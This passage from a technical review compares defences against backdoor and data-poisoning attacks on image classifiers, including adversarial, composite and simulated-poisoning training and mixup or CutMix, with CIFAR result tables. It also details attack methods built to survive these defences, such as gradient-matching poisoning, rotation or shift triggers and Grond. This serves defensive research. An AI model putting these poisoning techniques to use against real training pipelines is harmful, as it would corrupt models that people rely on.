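| Trigger | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, composite | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 checkerboard | 100.00% | 2.60% | 99.72% | 1.61% |
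| 2×2 checkerboard | 100.00% | 1.83% | 99.65% | 0.57% |
| 2×2 random patch | 98.54% | 1.40% | 96.45% | 0.46% |
| Four corners, clean-label | 88.64% | 0.18% | 98.71% | 0.04% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 98.47% | 3.74% | 94.45% | 6.69% |
| Blended random pattern | 100.00% | 5.48% | 99.91% | 22.88% |
| WaNet | 95.04% | 1.82% | 96.03% | 5.94% |
| Average | 97.24% | 2.44% | 97.85% | 5.46% |

Average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.89% to 56.18% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 drop is large enough to rule out the method for many uses. The blended random pattern also still succeeded 22.88% of the time on CIFAR-100, although the average success rate was low.

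The defence needs both a spatial search and a search over bounded pixel changes. Spatial training alone still left the blended trigger with a success rate of about 80%, and pixel-bounded training alone did not stop the patch. A Euclidean or perceptual limit worked about as well as the per-pixel limit, as long as the spatial search was kept. Combining pixel-bounded and perceptual training failed against patches.

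Whether composite training beats other defences depends on what data the defender has. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a trained network with a small set of clean images, left an average attack success rate of 7.77% on CIFAR-10 but kept clean accuracy at 88.20%. Many developers with trusted images would prefer that trade-off. On CIFAR-100, the same method left an attack success rate of 20.80%, with a clean accuracy of 61.80%. Anti-backdoor learning needs no clean images, since it looks for training examples that the network learns unusually fast and then makes the network unlearn them. On CIFAR-10, it left attack success rates ranging from 0% to 98.83%, depending on the trigger.

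In the journal version, composite training brought the success rate of almost every attack on CIFAR-10 below 10%. The sinusoidal wave was the exception, although its success rate also fell sharply. When Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% or 10% of the data with patches, the defence weakened the backdoor without removing it.

### Attackers who know the defence

Gao and colleagues also tried to break adversarial training. Their adaptive attacker makes small changes to 1% of the training images, all from the target class, and never puts the patch in the training data. The goal is for a network adversarially trained on these images to still assign any image with the patch to the target class. Finding the best changes would require retraining a network for every attempt, so the attack uses a shortcut called gradient matching. It adjusts the images until training on them pushes the weights in nearly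 the same direction as training on patched images with the target label would. The attacker periodically retrains the stand-in network used for this matching, using adversarial training as the defender would.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8/255 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16/255 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

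These results provide little evidence about how safe the defence is. The attack was weak, succeeding less than half the time even against ordinary training. Gao and colleagues also tested it only against pixel-bounded training, not spatial or composite training. A plain checkerboard in the training data defeats pixel-bounded training without any adaptation.

An attacker who expects spatial training could use a rotation or shift as the trigger. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) used a counterclockwise rotation of 16 degrees or a shift of six pixels to the right. They transformed and relabelled 5% of the training images. They also rotated the remaining images by random angles of up to 10 degrees, or shifted them by up to three pixels, and kept their correct labels, so that only the chosen rotation or shift would activate the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, both triggers succeeded more than 99.5%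 of the time, with clean accuracy above 90%. They also photographed real traffic signs at various angles with a phone. The network classified every sign at the chosen angle as a speed limit of 30 and classified the others correctly.

Xu and colleagues did not test these triggers against adversarial training, but we can guess the result from the budgets. In the coordinates used above, a rotation of 16 degrees changes one parameter of the map by 0.28, and a shift of six pixels changes one by 0.375. Both exceed the largest spatial budget that Gao and colleagues tried, 0.1, which is enough to undo only about 6 of the 16 degrees. The triggers therefore lie outside the spatial set, much as a checkerboard lies outside a pixel budget, and spatial training might even strengthen them. On a traffic-sign dataset, neural attention distillation cut the success rate of an ordinary patch trigger to 0.21%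 but left both movement triggers at 99.99%.

A backdoor can also survive when its trigger fits within the pixel budget. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Grond, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. The attacker uses a separate network trained on clean data to compute one faint pattern, with no value above 8/255, that shifts predictions for images of every kind towards the target class. The attacker then adds this pattern to correctly labelled images of that class. The attacker must also control the training process. After each pass through the data, the attacker finds the neurons that react most strongly to changes in their input and replaces their weights with the layer's average, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons.

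| Network | Attack success before and after adversarial training | Clean accuracy before and after | Accuracy under PGD before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.04% → 89.69% | 93.43% → 88.56% | 3.82% → 62.24% |
| VGG16 | 90.10% → 85.78% | 92.57% → 85.64% | 9.64% → 59.75% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.07% → 64.30% | 92.38% → 86.67% | 9.72% → 58.66% |

Xu, Liu and colleagues write that adversarial training does not lower the attack success rate. Their results do show a drop of 4 to 17 percentage points, but the backdoor still works on 64% to 90% of images. Their trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, the kind against which pixel-bounded training had looked strongest. The pattern also resembles features of the target class, so even a network without a backdoor may respond to it.

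On ResNet18, accuracy under PGD was 62%, but if the trigger turns almost 90% of images into the target class, accuracy on triggered images cannot be much above 20%. Either the PGD test used a smaller budget than the trigger, or PGD failed to find an effective perturbation within its budget. The paper does not give the budget for the adversarial training, so Grond's trigger may have exceeded it. Grond also doesn't carry over directly to data poisoning, because a defender who runs the training would leave out the step that spreads the backdoor.

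### Choosing the set without seeing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so they can't use it to tune the perturbation set as researchers do. They can measure clean accuracy, but it is a poor guide. A developer who picks the usual pixel budget of 8/255 would see a modest loss of accuracy and no sign that a patch backdoor had become stronger. Composite training reduces this risk by covering two broad families of trigger. However, Gao and colleagues chose its two searches after seeing which ones worked against much the same attacks, so the low success rates don't show how well it would work against an unfamiliar trigger. They also report no robust accuracy for it, so it is unclear how much it protects against adversarial examples.

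A recent method for models that learn to match images with captions widens the set in a different way. *GARD* (2026) combines a perturbation of the whole image with a square patch p, whose pixels may take any value from 0 to 1:

p* = argmax over p of [ 1 − sim( f(P(x, p, ℓ)), f(x) ) ]

P pastes the patch into image x at position ℓ, f gives the model's internal representation, and sim measures how similar two representations are. The defender searches for the patch that disturbs the representation most, without trying to reconstruct the attacker's pattern. Because pixel changes within the patch aren't limited to small ones, the set of allowed perturbations includes a checkerboard of the same size in the same place. The defender still has to choose the size of the square, and the set doesn't include rotations.

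In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yin, Wang and colleagues avoid having to match the perturbation to the trigger by using adversarial perturbations to find the poisoned images. They first train a network on the tampered data and run PGD on every training image. Poisoned images generally take more steps before the prediction changes, because the network strongly associates the trigger with the target class. For each of six attacks, the new prediction is the true label in at least 40% of cases. The defence treats the images that needed the most steps as suspects, gives them the label that PGD produced, and retrains. It starts with 20% of the data as suspects and lowers the share until clean accuracy stops improving.

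With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.73% to 0.33%, while clean accuracy fell from about 87% to 85%, a much smaller loss than composite training causes. But the final network learns from ordinary images, so there is no reason to expect it to resist adversarial examples, and Yin and colleagues report no robust accuracy. They also don't test an attacker who designs triggers so that PGD changes the network's prediction as quickly on poisoned images as on clean ones.

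In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) aim to protect models against tampering during both training and use. Their framework trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to the images, the labels and the test inputs. It then calculates how much tampering the predictions can provably withstand. The defender does not need to know the trigger's pattern, but must assume limits on how many training examples the attacker corrupts and how much each one changes. A 3×3 patch can change an image by a Euclidean distance of 5.2, and this kind of defence generally needs more noise to guarantee protection over larger distances, which lowers accuracy.

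## Mixing and cutting images

Composite adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 13 points. Some augmentations raise accuracy instead, which is why many developers already use them. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues claimed that these augmentations also protect against backdoors. If that were generally true, developers could add the defence with a few extra lines of training code and without losing accuracy.

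### Mixup, CutMix, cutout and MaxUp

Mixup averages two randomly chosen training images and averages their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂,  ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, an image of a bird and an image of a ship are blended like a double exposure and labelled "70% bird, 30% ship". If the bird image contains a black-and-white checkerboard, the difference between the checkerboard's black and white pixels shrinks from 1 to about 0.7.

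CutMix pastes a box from one image into the same place in another:

x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

The mask M is 0 inside the box and 1 elsewhere, and the labels are mixed in proportion to area. For a 32×32 image, each side of the box measures 32√(1 − λ) pixels. The centre of the box is chosen uniformly at random from the image, so part of the box may extend past the edge. Cutout blacks out the box instead of filling it from another image, and leaves the label unchanged.

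MaxUp makes several randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over j = 1, …, m of L(f(x̃ⱼ), y) ]

MaxUp falls between ordinary augmentation and adversarial training. In the earlier example, where one change in ten raises the loss from 0.1 to 3, MaxUp with four random copies includes the bad change 34% of the time. Its average loss is about 1.1, compared with 0.39 for ordinary augmentation and 3 for a perfect search.

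### Results against a patch

Borgnia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 after adding a 4×4 patch to images of one class, the target class, without changing any labels. They patched either the whole class (10% of the training set) or a tenth of it (1%). They then added the patch to test images of one other class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the same work, repeated the experiment with 20 runs per result instead of four.

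| Share of target class patched | Training | Attack success, 2020 | Clean accuracy, 2020 | Attack success, 2021 | Clean accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 100% | 85% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| 100% | Mixup | 100% | 85% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| 100% | CutMix | 36% | 94% | 14.1% | 94.2% |
| 10% | Ordinary | 57% | 94% | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| 10% | Mixup | 42% | 95% | 23.9% | 94.4% |
| 10% | CutMix | 23% | 95% | 7.0% | 95.1% |

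According to the 2020 paper's abstract, CutMix raises accuracy by 9%. That gain, from 85% to 94%, is relative to a network that the poisoning had already damaged. When every bird in the training set has a patch, the network can recognise birds by the patch alone and then fails on birds without one. If accuracy stayed at 94% on nine classes and fell to zero on the tenth, the average would be about 85%, the undefended network's score. CutMix therefore mostly repaired the damage. When only a tenth of the class was patched, the undefended network already scored 94%, and CutMix added about one point.

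CutMix worked better in the 2021 experiments at both poison rates. Those results are more reliable because they come from more runs, but the position of the patch may also matter. The 2021 researchers put the patch in a random place on each image, while the 2020 paper does not state where it went.

CutMix also did better than filtering the training data. With a tenth of the class patched, the attack succeeded 48.3% of the time after spectral-signature filtering and 44.0% after activation clustering, about as often as with no defence. In the same paper, Borgnia and colleagues tested CutMix and mixup against two more elaborate attacks. CutMix reduced the success rate of Turner's clean-label attack from 65% to 15%, and mixup reduced it to 25%. For a hidden-trigger attack, which keeps the patch out of the training images, CutMix reduced the rate from 60% to 10% and mixup reduced it to 20%. Each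 rate comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between mixup and CutMix could be due to chance.

### How often the box hits the trigger

Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix works because it can cut the patch apart. A short calculation based on the CutMix procedure, not on experiments, shows how often that happens.

For a 32×32 image and λ = 0.5, the box is meant to replace half the area, so each side is 22.6 pixels long and lies 11.3 pixels from the box's centre. If a 4×4 trigger sits in the bottom right corner, the box touches it only when the box's centre is within 15.3 pixels of both the bottom and right edges of the image. The probability is 15.3/32, or 48%, for each edge and 23% for both, so the box misses the trigger 77% of the time. The box covers the trigger completely when its centre is within 11.3 pixels of both edges, which has a probability of about 13%.

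| Position of the 4×4 trigger | Untouched | Cut | Fully replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| Centre | 31% | 35% | 34% |

A trigger in a random position falls between the two. It is untouched in a little over half of cases, cut in a fifth and replaced in just over a quarter. The choice of λ hardly matters for a trigger in the corner, since averaging over boxes of every size changes each share by less than one percentage point.

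Breaking the trigger should therefore give only limited protection against a corner patch. But CutMix also produces pictures that contain part of a bird, carry part of the label "bird" and have no patch, an effect that *DP-InstaHide* emphasises. A box pasted onto a patched bird completely hides a corner patch 13% of the time, and a box cut from a patched bird and pasted onto a ship contains none of the patch 77% of the time. The two cases are equally likely, so about 45% of mixtures between a patched bird and another class have no trace of the patch. For a trigger in the centre, the share is about 32%. To fit the labels of these pictures, the network has to learn what birds look like.

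Mixup never does this, which may explain why it fails when every bird has a patch. A mixture that is 70% bird also contains the patch at 70% of its contrast, so a network can predict the exact share of "bird" in the label from the patch's contrast alone. When only a tenth of the birds have the patch, most mixtures with a bird have no patch, and mixup gives some protection.

So mixing labels is not enough by itself, at least when the whole class is poisoned. Cutout would test whether damaging the patch is enough, since it does not mix labels, but neither paper tried it on a patch attack. Comparing a corner patch with a central one would also help, because CutMix cuts the central patch more than three times as often, while the corner patch yields more patch-free birds.

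### The claim of no trade-off

Borgnia and colleagues tested MaxUp only against Witches' Brew, an attack that has no trigger. The attacker makes faint changes to some training images so that the trained network misclassifies one particular test image. In these tests, the attacker altered 1% of the whole training set, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. Borgnia and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who computes the changes on a network trained with the same augmentation the defender uses.

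| Training | Success, unaware attacker | Success, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

The augmentations that preserved accuracy still let the adaptive attacker succeed at least 60% of the time. Only MaxUp kept this attacker's success rate low, but it lowered accuracy by six points, which undercuts the "without an accuracy tradeoff" in the paper's title. The ranking also differs from the one in the patch experiments, since CutMix was the weakest method against an unaware attacker. A defender therefore cannot assume that the best augmentation against one kind of poisoning will also be the best against others.

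*DP-InstaHide* adds a mathematical guarantee, based on differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the result. The defender averages k images and adds random noise. For a given amount of noise, the guarantee is at least k times as strong as without averaging. The paper combines this with an earlier theorem on poisoning. In its simplest form, if J is the attacker's expected cost, which is low when the attack works, then altering l examples cannot push it below

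e^(−lε) · J(clean data)

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The bound weakens quickly as l grows. Patching a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class means l = 500. Even with a very strict ε of 0.01, the attacker could reduce the cost to e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of its original value, so the guarantee provides practically no protection against a backdoor on this scale. The paper's drop from 98.3% to 14.1% came from plain CutMix and does not depend on the theorem.

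### False labels and pasted triggers

All the patch results above come from images with correct labels. Gao and colleagues also found that mixup and CutMix weakened a clean-label patch, but called the results against dirty-label patches "far from satisfactory".

The calculation above suggests a reason. Suppose the attacker has put the patch in the corner of a truck image and labelled it "bird", and CutMix replaces half of the image with part of a ship image. The label becomes half "bird" and half "ship", but the image contains no bird. In the 77% of cases where the patch is intact, only the patch can account for the "bird" half of the label. With a correctly labelled bird image, the network could have used the bird itself.

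Pasting can also spread the trigger. A box cut from a poisoned image carries a complete corner patch into another picture 13% of the time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, note that this is a particular risk with Attentive CutMix, which pastes the region a network responds to most. On a poisoned image, that region is likely to be the trigger.

Their alternative, AttentionMix, finds the region in the same way but blends it with the matching region of the other image instead of pasting it, weighting each image by how important the region is in it. This may not weaken a patch in a corner much. If the region gets 90% of the network's attention in the poisoned image and 10% in the other, the formula keeps the patch at 90% of its strength.

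Zhu and colleagues use AttentionMix as one part of a larger defence. A first network learns to spot poisoned images, which it tends to classify with unusual confidence early in training. A second network trains on the remaining images with AttentionMix, then also on the suspicious images, using labels that the first network helps to correct. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set and added the parts of the defence one at a time.

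| Attack | No defence | Filtering | Filtering and AttentionMix | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, dirty-label | 100.00% | 10.01% | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| Blended, dirty-label | 99.76% | 76.70% | 1.42% | 0.63% |
| WaNet, dirty-label | 95.84% | 90.97% | 25.16% | 0.54% |
| Trigger that varies by image, dirty-label | 95.18% | 93.04% | 50.01% | 1.13% |
| Turner's attack, clean-label | 96.93% | 2.70% | 2.09% | 1.01% |

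Augmentation clearly helped against the dirty-label attacks here, especially the blended trigger, but it only had to handle the poisoned images that the filter had missed. Clean accuracy with the full method stayed close to 94%, so augmentation looks more promising as a second layer of defence than on its own.

AttentionMix's advantage over CutMix is less clear. When Zhu and colleagues replaced AttentionMix with CutMix in the full method, the attack success rates were 0.40% for the patch, 1.07% for the blended trigger and 1.16% for Turner's attack, all close to the AttentionMix results. They report a large advantage for AttentionMix on the other two attacks. However, in their table, CutMix has the same clean accuracy and the same attack success rate on both of these attacks, and so does mixup, which looks like a copying error.

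### Attackers who augment their own triggers

An attacker can also use augmentation. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, first showed how fragile an ordinary patch can be. They poisoned 25% of all training images with a 3×3 patch in one corner. Moving the patch by two or three pixels at test time reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Flipping each test image horizontally reduced it to about 1%, as did shrinking the image by four pixels and placing it at a random position on a black background.

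They then strengthened the attack by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images before training. The network learned to recognise the patch in many positions and sizes, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time under each of these transformations. It also worked on printed pictures photographed with a camera, where the ordinary patch failed. The experiment shows that a defence relying on a trigger's fixed position is easy to get around. It does not show that the stronger trigger would survive training with CutMix, because the flipping and shrinking defences change the image at test time.

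CutMix has a similar weakness if the attacker repeats the patch in all four corners, as Turner and colleagues did to survive flips and crops. With λ = 0.5, the box is 22.6 pixels wide and the gap between two corner patches is 24 pixels, so the box can touch at most one patch and leaves at least three intact on the image that receives it. Repeating the patch defeats only part of the defence, because a larger box could reach more corners and CutMix would still produce some birds without any patch.

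Attackers also have to limit augmentation. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) trains a network to generate triggers for datasets in which some classes have very few images. Weak augmentations during that training raised attack success by 3.5 percentage points, but stronger ones lowered it, especially for the rare classes, because the network could no longer learn an effective trigger.

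More recent work studies generative data augmentation, in which an image generator produces new variants of the training images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that this weakened most existing clean-label attacks, including COMBAT, whose performance dropped by 14.84%. The paper also introduces an attack designed to survive the generator. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defender's set-up, this attack succeeded almost every time on versions of CIFAR-10 and the celebrity-photo dataset CelebA. On a dataset with 196 types of car, it succeeded 39.91% of the time, far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing. When the attacker prepared the images with a different network from the one the defender trained, the success rate usually stayed above 70%.

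Other recent defences give mixing a smaller role. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) protects networks that learn mostly from unlabelled images. Blurring the images and using a more cautious loss function had already reduced attack success from 90% to 1%, but lowered clean accuracy. The researchers added mixup mainly to recover that accuracy, mixing unlabelled images with labelled ones, which they considered less likely to be poisoned.

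Augmentation has also done little outside photography. In *Active Poisoning* (2024), researchers poisoned 5% of the training data for systems that interpret electrical signals from the brain. Adding noise, rescaling the signal, shifting its frequencies and weakening individual channels generally gave no significant protection. With weakened channels, for example, attacks on one network still succeeded between 81% and 96% of the time. None of these changes mixes two recordings or their labels, so the result is only weak evidence of how CutMix would perform on such data.

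## Training on simulated poisoning

Mixup and CutMix alter training images without targeting a particular attack. Geiping and colleagues instead let a simulated attacker choose the changes. At every training step, their defence poisons part of the batch and trains the network to give the right answers anyway. This works well against several kinds of poisoning. Against patch triggers, though, random patches protected the network much better than patches found by a computationally intensive search. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found worst-case changes more effective than random ones.

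### From perturbed inputs to poisoned data

Ordinary adversarial training already comes with a guarantee against one kind of poisoning. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied attackers who slightly alter correctly labelled training images in order to lower a network's accuracy on all clean inputs. They proved that, for any network,

loss on the original data ≤ worst-case loss on the tampered data

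as long as the attacker moved no image further than the training budget. Suppose the attacker changes a pixel value from 100 to 106 and the defender trains with a budget of 8. The search around the tampered value covers 98 to 114, which includes the original 100, so a network that copes with the whole range also copes with the original image.

A backdoor attacker leaves accuracy on clean inputs alone, so a limit on the clean loss gives no protection. Geiping and colleagues therefore wrote a new objective, starting from targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular test image. Let xₜ be that image, yₜ the false label the attacker wants, and p the poisoned training images. Training on data that include p produces the weights θ(p). The attacker solves

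min over p of L(xₜ, yₜ; θ(p))

where L is the loss of a network with the given weights. A low loss on the false label means that the attack works. One optimisation contains another here, because each choice of p requires a training run to find θ(p).

The defender wants this loss to be high and may also change the training images, by an amount Δ from a permitted set S:

min over p, max over Δ in S, of L(xₜ, yₜ; θ(p + Δ))

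A defender who knew the attacker's changes could simply subtract them. Since the defender knows neither the changes nor the target, Geiping and colleagues replace the real target with random images from the training data and average over them:

max over Δ in S of E₍ₓₜ,ᵧₜ₎ [ min over p of L(xₜ, yₜ; θ(p + Δ)) ]

Attacker and defender both alter the training images, so the defender can run any published poisoning attack as the inner step.

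In practice, the weight update takes the place of Δ, which the defender never computes. In a batch of 128 images, the algorithm places each image in a "poison" group with probability 0.75, so about 96 land there and the other 32 become targets. If "bird" is the most common label in the poison group, the algorithm gives all the targets the false label "bird". It then alters the 96 images slightly by gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, so that training on them with their true labels imitates training on the 32 falsely labelled targets. The defender takes only five optimisation steps, compared with about 250 for a real attacker, and works directly on the network being trained. Finally, the algorithm recombines the two groups, restores every original label and updates the weights. The network then learns to recognise a truck among the targets as a truck while the altered images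 push it towards "bird".

### Targeted attacks and hidden triggers

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with 20 trials per attack. They kept the network design fixed but varied how much of the network the defender retrained on the poisoned data. One attack, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the target with poisoned images in the network's internal representation. In the hidden-trigger attack, the patch again appears only on test images.

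| Attack | Part retrained | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | Whole network, from scratch | 90.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.50% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, fine-tuned | 80.00% | 0.00% | 8.33% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100.00% | 10.00% | 0.00% |
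| Hidden trigger | Last layer only | 55.59% | 24.78% | 3.32% |

Training on simulated gradient matching protected the network from the hidden-trigger attack better than training on a simulation of that attack itself. Geiping and colleagues compare this with ordinary adversarial training, where training against the strongest attack also helps against weaker ones. Clean accuracy rose from 86.07% to 87.94% in this test. However, the defender retrained only the last layer, using features already trained with the defence.

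Those features seem to provide much of the protection. When Geiping and colleagues kept them but retrained the last layer in the ordinary way, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 10% when the defence stayed on. Their plots of the network's internal representation suggest an explanation, since the defended network classified poisoned images near the target as the target's true class, despite their different training labels.

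The attackers in these tests knew about the defence wherever that was feasible. They trained their own copy of the network with the defender's algorithm and settings, then computed the poisoned images on it. Geiping and colleagues also tried running the simulated poisoning while the attacker crafted the images, but the extra randomness weakened the attack. MetaPoison is an exception, because Geiping and colleagues took ready-made poisoned images from its creators.

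The defence makes training much slower and lowers accuracy somewhat. Defending against Witches' Brew lengthened training from 16 minutes to over four hours and reduced clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32%. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, also tested the method on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using half of each batch as poison. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 40% to zero, but accuracy fell from 61.80% to 53.54% and training took seven hours instead of one. Their own method, which repeatedly drops training images whose gradients resemble no others in their class, also stopped the attack, with 57.50% accuracy and no extra training time.

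The same researchers later described a faster way to train on altered images in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022). Their method adds to each image the largest change that barely affects the network's prediction, plus fresh random noise at each pass. Against Witches' Brew, both this method and simulated poisoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero with clean accuracy above 91%, but the noise method took 37 minutes and simulated poisoning took four and a half hours. The simulated attacker may therefore not be essential against faint poisoning, because these carefully computed images stop working when disturbed slightly, and noise can do that too.

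### Visible patches

A visible patch doesn't depend on such delicate changes. Geiping and colleagues put a 4×4 trigger in the bottom right corner of 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. These images were all correctly labelled and came from the target class, making up half of it. They used two triggers, a checkerboard of random coloured pixels and a small Firefox logo.

For these attacks, the simulated poisoner also uses patches. In the simplest version, it draws a random checkerboard with sides of 3 to 12 pixels for each class, then pastes the patches at random places onto images from randomly chosen pairs of classes. If the same patch appears on birds and trucks that keep their correct labels, it doesn't help the network tell the two classes apart. The real trigger still appears only on birds, so the network has to apply what it learns from the other patches to the trigger as well.

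| Training | Success, noise trigger | Success, logo trigger | Clean accuracy (noise, logo) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.89% | 79.68% | 91.77%, 91.67% | 17 minutes |
| Random noise patches | 29.77% | 66.06% | 92.00%, 91.88% | 20 minutes |
| Larger noise patches | 33.87% | 54.45% | 88.91%, 89.02% | 20 minutes |
| Optimised patches | 62.70% | 79.86% | 91.77%, 92.01% | About 6 hours |
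| Patches from other images | 25.80% | 25.62% | 91.41%, 91.15% | 17 minutes |

Training on noise helped mainly against the noise trigger. Patches cut from other training images worked about equally well against both triggers, with almost no loss of accuracy and no extra time. Data filters gave little protection here. For instance, with activation clustering, the noise trigger succeeded 79.72% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 81.06%.

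At a success rate of 25%, the attack still works on one triggered image in four. Gao's composite training left much lower success rates but reduced clean accuracy far more. The two defences were tested against different attacks, so the figures don't show which is stronger. Developers who cannot give up accuracy would probably still prefer the image patches.

### Augmentation as a simulated attack

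CutMix, used here with a fixed 16×16 square, is the best defence in that table. Geiping and colleagues argue that several augmentations are special cases of their algorithm, each simulating a particular attack.

Mixup corresponds to a watermark attack, in which the attacker lays a faint copy of the target over a poisoned image. Mixup with a mixing factor of 0.9 gives the same image as a watermark at 10% strength. Cutout corresponds to a patch attack in which the simulated poisoner always chooses a plain grey patch.

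The general algorithm restores the original labels, so its closest equivalent is cutout, which leaves labels unchanged. Mixup and CutMix change the label as well as the image. Geiping and colleagues change the label in CutMix because a large piece of another image changes what the picture shows. Mixing the labels probably matters more to the defence than hiding the trigger, since a randomly placed 16×16 square misses a 4×4 trigger in the corner at least 86% of the time.

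The objective requires training against the most effective poison, but mixup, CutMix and cutout alter the data at random rather than searching for the worst case. A developer who has a particular attack in mind can use the equivalence to come up with new augmentations, but it doesn't guarantee that an augmentation will stop the attack it resembles.

### The search for the worst patch

Training with optimised patches took about 22 times as long as training with no defence and gave no clear benefit, although according to the min-max objective these patches should have worked best. Against the noise trigger, the attack success rate was 62.70% with a standard error of 12.28 points, so the apparent improvement on 69.89% could easily be chance. Against the logo trigger, the success rate did not fall.

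The search optimised only the colours inside the patch, again by gradient matching, for five steps, and left the patch's shape and position random. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the matching objective or the settings may have been unsuitable, or that the search should have included shape and position. They did not test these explanations.

Position is difficult to search because it is discrete. A gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the loss, but not whether moving the whole patch ten pixels to the left would, so the defender has to try each position separately. A 4×4 patch fits into a 32×32 image in 29 × 29 = 841 positions, so a five-step search at every position would take 4,205 gradients per image for each weight update. Allowing every rectangle with sides from 3 to 12 pixels raises the number of possible placements to 65,025.

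The colours are also harder to optimise than a small perturbation. Within a budget of 8/255, the loss often changes almost linearly, so a few gradient steps get close to the maximum. Colours inside a patch can take any value from 0 to 1, and over that range the loss can have many separate peaks. A gradient search climbs the peak nearest to its starting point. Five steps of 0.01 would move a value by at most 0.05. If the search began with a faint pattern, it would have ended with one too, and the network would have had little training on anything like a black-and-white checkerboard. The paper does not give the starting pattern, so this is a guess.

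A second possible reason is that random patches are more varied than searched ones, and so cover the attacker's choice of trigger better. A search finds patterns that the current network is already weak against, but the attacker chose the checkerboard or logo before training began. Better optimisation would not fix this mismatch. The difference between noise and image patches in the table supports this explanation, since neither involves a search and the more varied kind worked against both triggers.

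The weight update in adversarial training relies on the inner search coming close to the true maximum. When the search falls short, the update only makes the network resist the patches the search found. Geiping's result therefore shows that with a small trigger, a weak search can be worse than no search, not that training on the true worst patch would fail. A defender should compare a search with random patches before spending compute on it.

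### Patches added only at test time

The same search does work when the attacker leaves the training data alone and adds an adversarial patch to test images. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained networks against rectangles that could appear anywhere in the image. To avoid running PGD at every position, they first slid a grey rectangle over the image and kept the position where it raised the loss most. They then ran PGD on the colours inside the rectangle. A faster version tried only the few positions where the image's gradient was largest.

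The networks were tested on stop signs with adversarial stickers. The network trained on rectangles recognised over 90% of the signs, or about 85% with the faster search. The best network with a pixel budget recognised fewer than half under strong attacks. The test used only 40 signs, but the gap is large. It also shows that matching the perturbation set to the attack matters for test-time patches as well as for triggers.

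Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, optimised position and colours together. After each gradient step on the colours, their search tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the move that raises the loss most. The training objective gives equal weight to patched and clean images:

min over θ of E [ max over m, δ of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ), y) ] + E [ L(f(x), y) ]

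where the mask m sets the position of the patch and δ its colours. On CIFAR-10, they used 8×8 patches that stayed clear of the centre of the image, and measured robust accuracy against an attack that optimised both position and colours. The last column limits the search during training to 50 forward passes through the network.

| Training patches | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 25 search steps | Robust accuracy, 50 forward passes |
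|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | – |
| Random colours, random position | 90.9% | 0.1% | – |
| Optimised colours, fixed position | 89.9% | 14.9% | 23.1% |
| Optimised colours, random position | 90.9% | 36.7% | 64.3% |
| Optimised colours and position | 91.2% | 54.9% | 43.5% |

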